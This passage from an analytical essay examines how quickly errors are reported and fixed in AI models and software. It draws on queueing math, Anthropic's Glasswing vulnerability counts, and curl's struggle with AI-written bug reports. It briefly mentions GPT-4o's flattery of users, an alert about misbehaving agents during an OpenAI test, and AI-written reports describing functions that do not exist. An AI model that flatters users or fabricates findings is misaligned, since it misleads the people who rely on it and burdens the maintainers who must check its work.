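The same trial could test the volunteer's dilemma by telling some users that one other person had seen the same answer and others that 99 people had. The theory predicts that nobody would report the error in 4% of the pairs and 20% of the groups of 100. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 64 groups of each size, or roughly 6,500 users, which is a small number for a popular chatbot.

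Insiders are harder to study, because nobody can ethically stage a real cover-up to see who speaks out. A company could plant a harmless safety fault in its internal systems and offer anonymous reporting to randomly chosen teams. This would show whether anonymity helps people report ordinary faults, but much less about what employees do when a report might delay a product launch or get their manager fired. To study that, researchers would need to compare companies before and after a new law protected their staff. They would need records of internal reports, which companies now keep private.

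## Is finding or fixing the slow step?

Getting more people to report errors speeds up correction only if someone deals with the reports. Anthropic's models now find thousands of flaws in other people's software, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) expresses optimism that this will help defenders fix flaws faster than ever. Daniel Stenberg, who has to answer such reports, is less optimistic. He leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer program with many billions of installations. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he wrote that all the project's key maintainers felt overloaded and that "we must act to survive".

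### The cost of reversing an error

Restoring the previous version of a Wikipedia article takes one click, so nearly all the time it takes to correct an error there is spent finding it. Fixing an AI model can take anywhere from minutes to months. A developer can rewrite the model's standing instructions or tighten a filter within hours, because neither step changes the model itself. Restoring an earlier version takes hours or days (about 24 hours for GPT-4o) and loses whatever the new version did better. Retraining is usually slowest, and it can introduce new errors because it may change answers that were already right.

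The deployment corrections that O'Brien and colleagues listed in 2023 are all steps a developer can take without retraining. In a scenario they invented, a company raises its limit on hourly requests, and people use the extra capacity to run AI agents that destabilise a small country. The company brings back the old limit but exempts customers such as emergency services. It then needs several months to identify the culprits and add other protections before it can lift the limit again. Developers' accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe similar steps. OpenAI changed a system prompt before it restored the old GPT-4o, and Anthropic returned Claude Code to earlier settings.

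The cost of a reversal also affects how sure a company needs to be before it acts. Suppose a real fault would do $10 million of damage if left alone, and restoring the old version would cost $1 million in disruption. Restoring it is worthwhile once the chance that the fault is real passes 10%. If the disruption cost only $100,000, the threshold would fall to 1%, and staff could act on the first few complaints. O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on possible restrictions with customers in advance and arranging fallback systems for them, which should lower the cost of disruption.

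### When reports arrive faster than people can handle them

Suppose a team receives 50 reports a week and can close 40. The backlog grows by 10 a week and reaches 520 after a year, when a new report would wait 13 weeks. If searchers found each fault a month sooner, the team would still close 40 reports a week. If more searchers raised the number of reports to 60 a week, the backlog would grow twice as fast.

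Delays become long even before a team is overloaded. In a standard model of a queue, where reports arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(40 − a) weeks, where a is the number of reports a week. That is less than a day at 30 reports a week, half a week at 38, and a full week at 39. Even if reports fell from 50 a week to 35 after that first year, the team would need another two years to clear the backlog of 520.

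Triage can keep serious reports from waiting. If five of the 50 weekly reports are serious and the team can recognise them immediately, it can handle those first. But recognising them is difficult. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, cites an analysis in which Anthropic's Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws it found as high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A team that relied on Claude's ratings would move 46 of its 50 reports to the front of the queue, which is more than it can handle.

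A long queue is only one reason for delay after detection. At OpenAI, staff looked into the June alert about misbehaving agents and still let the test run.

### Software flaws in 2026

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, by the technology site Clubic, reports more than 100,000 for the year by mid-November. Anthropic has contributed through Project Glasswing, which since April has given selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes running totals. The table shows its totals for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

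| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck drew a harsher conclusion from the same records. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic's findings grew by 11,813, while the number marked as fixed grew by only 15.

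KIberblick explains why the counts differ. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The higher number measures repairs better, but it is still only 12% of the flaws reported. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article by promoting its own products.

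The backlog has grown much as in the queue example. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). From then until 2 November, Anthropic sent about 149 reports a week and maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week. The number reported but not patched therefore grew by about 126 a week, to 4,458. At 23 a week, patching them all would take nearly four years.

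That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Judging by the September count in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), Anthropic sent roughly half of the reports after early September, so maintainers had less than two months to act on those. Some of the unreviewed reports will also be false alarms that need no patch.

Outside firms hadn't reviewed about 28,000 of the possible flaws, and Anthropic hadn't sent those to maintainers. Anthropic was also holding back many confirmed flaws because it lacked the capacity to report them. It calls human review the "rate limiting step". The detection delay for all these flaws continues, even though a program has found them.

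In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which lets projects avoid the wait by sending findings directly to those that ask for them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page warns that the reports haven't had human review and recommends the service to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The service shortens Anthropic's queue, but maintainers have to do the checking instead. VulnCheck reports that of 34 published OSS Scanner reports about curl, the project decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, confirmed six, all of low severity, and hadn't yet decided on nine.

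Large companies can repair far more flaws. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. Microsoft pays its engineers and controls its own code, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. This difference suggests that repair is slow mainly where the people doing it lack time or money.

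Software that connects AI models to other systems has a backlog of unfixed flaws too. The company Alt Security looked for flaws in programs built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to let AI assistants use outside tools. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reported that developers had fixed the five flaws the company had publicly identified, but that many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed. Publicity may speed up repairs, or Alt Security may have waited for a fix before publishing.

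The size of a backlog of unpatched flaws doesn't directly measure harm. VulnCheck attributed 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them. Most unpatched flaws may never hurt anyone, but nobody can reliably predict which ones will.

### How curl ended its bounty

In September 2025, curl was receiving three or four security reports a week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Its seven-person security team usually replied within an hour. Most reports did not describe a security flaw, but the team could take anywhere from hours to several days to determine that.

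AI-written reports then became a serious burden. Some described functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. The project ended its bounty at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg called the move a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026), and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

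From then on, the reports were much better. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says poor reports were no longer a problem, although nearly every report involved AI to some extent. When someone online asked what curl had done, Stenberg, under his username bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the bounty had also removed the incentive to send in junk, but it ended just as the tools were improving, so the case doesn't show how much the money had mattered.

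For curl, the slow step was checking reports, which comes between finding flaws and fixing them. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for a talk, Stenberg (2026) says that higher-quality reports take longer to process and rarely include a fix, but that once the team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. A plausible report about a real bug may still not describe a security flaw, and only someone who knows the program well can tell.

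In October, about ten reports a day arrived for several days in a row, about 20 times the rate of a year earlier. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026* described a new version of curl that fixed 24 flaws after a six-week cycle. When he wrote, the team had already confirmed five more. Eight days later that number had risen to thirteen, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

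On 26 October, curl began to handle flaws of low and medium severity in public. More than 90% of its reports in recent years had been below high severity, so few now need private handling. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, invited anyone to comment on whether a reported flaw is real and how serious it is. This may bring in more people to check reports. But attackers can also read about a minor flaw before a patch exists, and could read about a serious one if the team underestimates it.

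### Errors that survive in copies

Correcting an error where it started may leave copies elsewhere. In 2008 a student, Dylan Breves, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. Randall's *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* (The New Yorker, 2014) describes how newspapers and a book later used the name, and how Wikipedia came to cite a newspaper article as evidence for it. An editor who wanted to remove the name would then have faced what looked like independent support for it.

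The fake quotation that Wikipedia's editors removed three times spread in a similar way. Shane Fitzgerald, a student in Dublin, had attributed it to the composer Maurice Jarre just after Jarre's death in 2009. Newspapers copied it into their obituaries and left it there until Fitzgerald told them, about a month later. Suppose a website corrects a false claim in six hours, but ten newspapers copy it first and each takes 30 days to correct it. The website could truthfully report a correction time of six hours, but the average across all eleven publications is about 27 days.

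Scientific papers also keep being cited after they are retracted. In *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report*, Schneider, Ye and colleagues (2020) tracked citations of a report on a nutritional supplement trial, which a journal had retracted in 2008 because of falsified data. Of 112 later papers whose citations they could examine, 107 didn't mention the retraction. The retraction did little for readers who learned of the trial from another paper.

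Software has the same problem, because a patch helps only people who install it. After the October release, Stenberg prepared updates for three older versions of curl, which took 55 patches. An AI model can also keep a false claim it learned from a webpage after someone corrects the page. Its developer may not know which page the claim came from, so even a diligent website owner can't warn everyone who needs to know.

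### Deadlines, patches and automatic rollback

From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will shorten the deadlines after which it publishes the flaws it has reported. The usual deadline will fall from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws and to 45 for others. If a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will allow more time for flaws that can't be fixed quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure, and will keep its seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using.

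Anthropic's reasons are that models can now help write fixes, and that when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. VulnCheck's figures are consistent with more rediscovery. Findings from Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, although some may repeat Anthropic's own findings. If attackers are likely to find a flaw soon, keeping it secret for 90 days protects users less than it used to.

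But a deadline doesn't give maintainers more hours. In the queue example, a team that handled reports in order would start missing a 90-day deadline after about 51 weeks and a 30-day deadline after about 17. Short deadlines work best for companies that could assign more people to repairs but haven't. In an overloaded project, they may pull staff from a serious new flaw to a minor one that is about to become public. Finders also have to enforce their deadlines. Anthropic had reports of high and critical flaws that were still unpublished after 90 days, and it has given those maintainers another 30.

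Patches written by AI add capacity, but the gain is small if assessing reports takes most of the time. Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy is to attach a candidate patch when its tools produce one. Suppose the team in the example spends five hours assessing each report and one hour repairing the flaw. If AI wrote perfect patches instantly, the team could handle 48 reports a week instead of 40, but its backlog would still grow. The table compares this with other changes, each starting from no backlog.

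| Change | Reports a week | Capacity a week | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 | 520 |
| Searchers send twice as many reports | 100 | 40 | 3,120 |
| AI writes every patch | 50 | 48 | 104 |
| AI halves the time needed to assess a report | 50 | 68 | No lasting backlog |
| Finders must prove each flaw, which cuts reports by 30% | 35 | 40 | No lasting backlog |

Real patches also need review. Stenberg suspects that some people who send AI-assisted changes to curl don't understand them, and the project now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time.

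Requiring proof from finders looks more promising. KIberblick runs a small AI search, checking every finding and attaching evidence before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and says 80% now have a fix, far above Anthropic's 12%. However, KIberblick is describing its own service, and maintainers can handle a small number of reports more easily. The checking still takes time, but the finder does it, so a person who sends many reports can't pass all the work to someone else.

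These remedies should carry over best to faults in the software around an AI model, such as a routing error. A fault in what the model has learned may not be fixable with a small patch, which makes automatic rollback more attractive. A developer would choose warning signs in advance and restore the previous version whenever one appeared, without waiting to find the cause. Suppose five of 100 updates are faulty, and the system reverses four of them but also reverses five good ones. Five of its nine rollbacks would be false corrections, but each would only delay an improvement while staff investigated.

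Automatic rollback depends on measuring the right thing, so it probably wouldn't have caught GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI's tests didn't measure. A developer could reduce the risk of missing such a fault by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version for a few weeks. A news story that made people complain more should raise complaints in both groups, whereas a fault in the update would raise them only among users of the new version.
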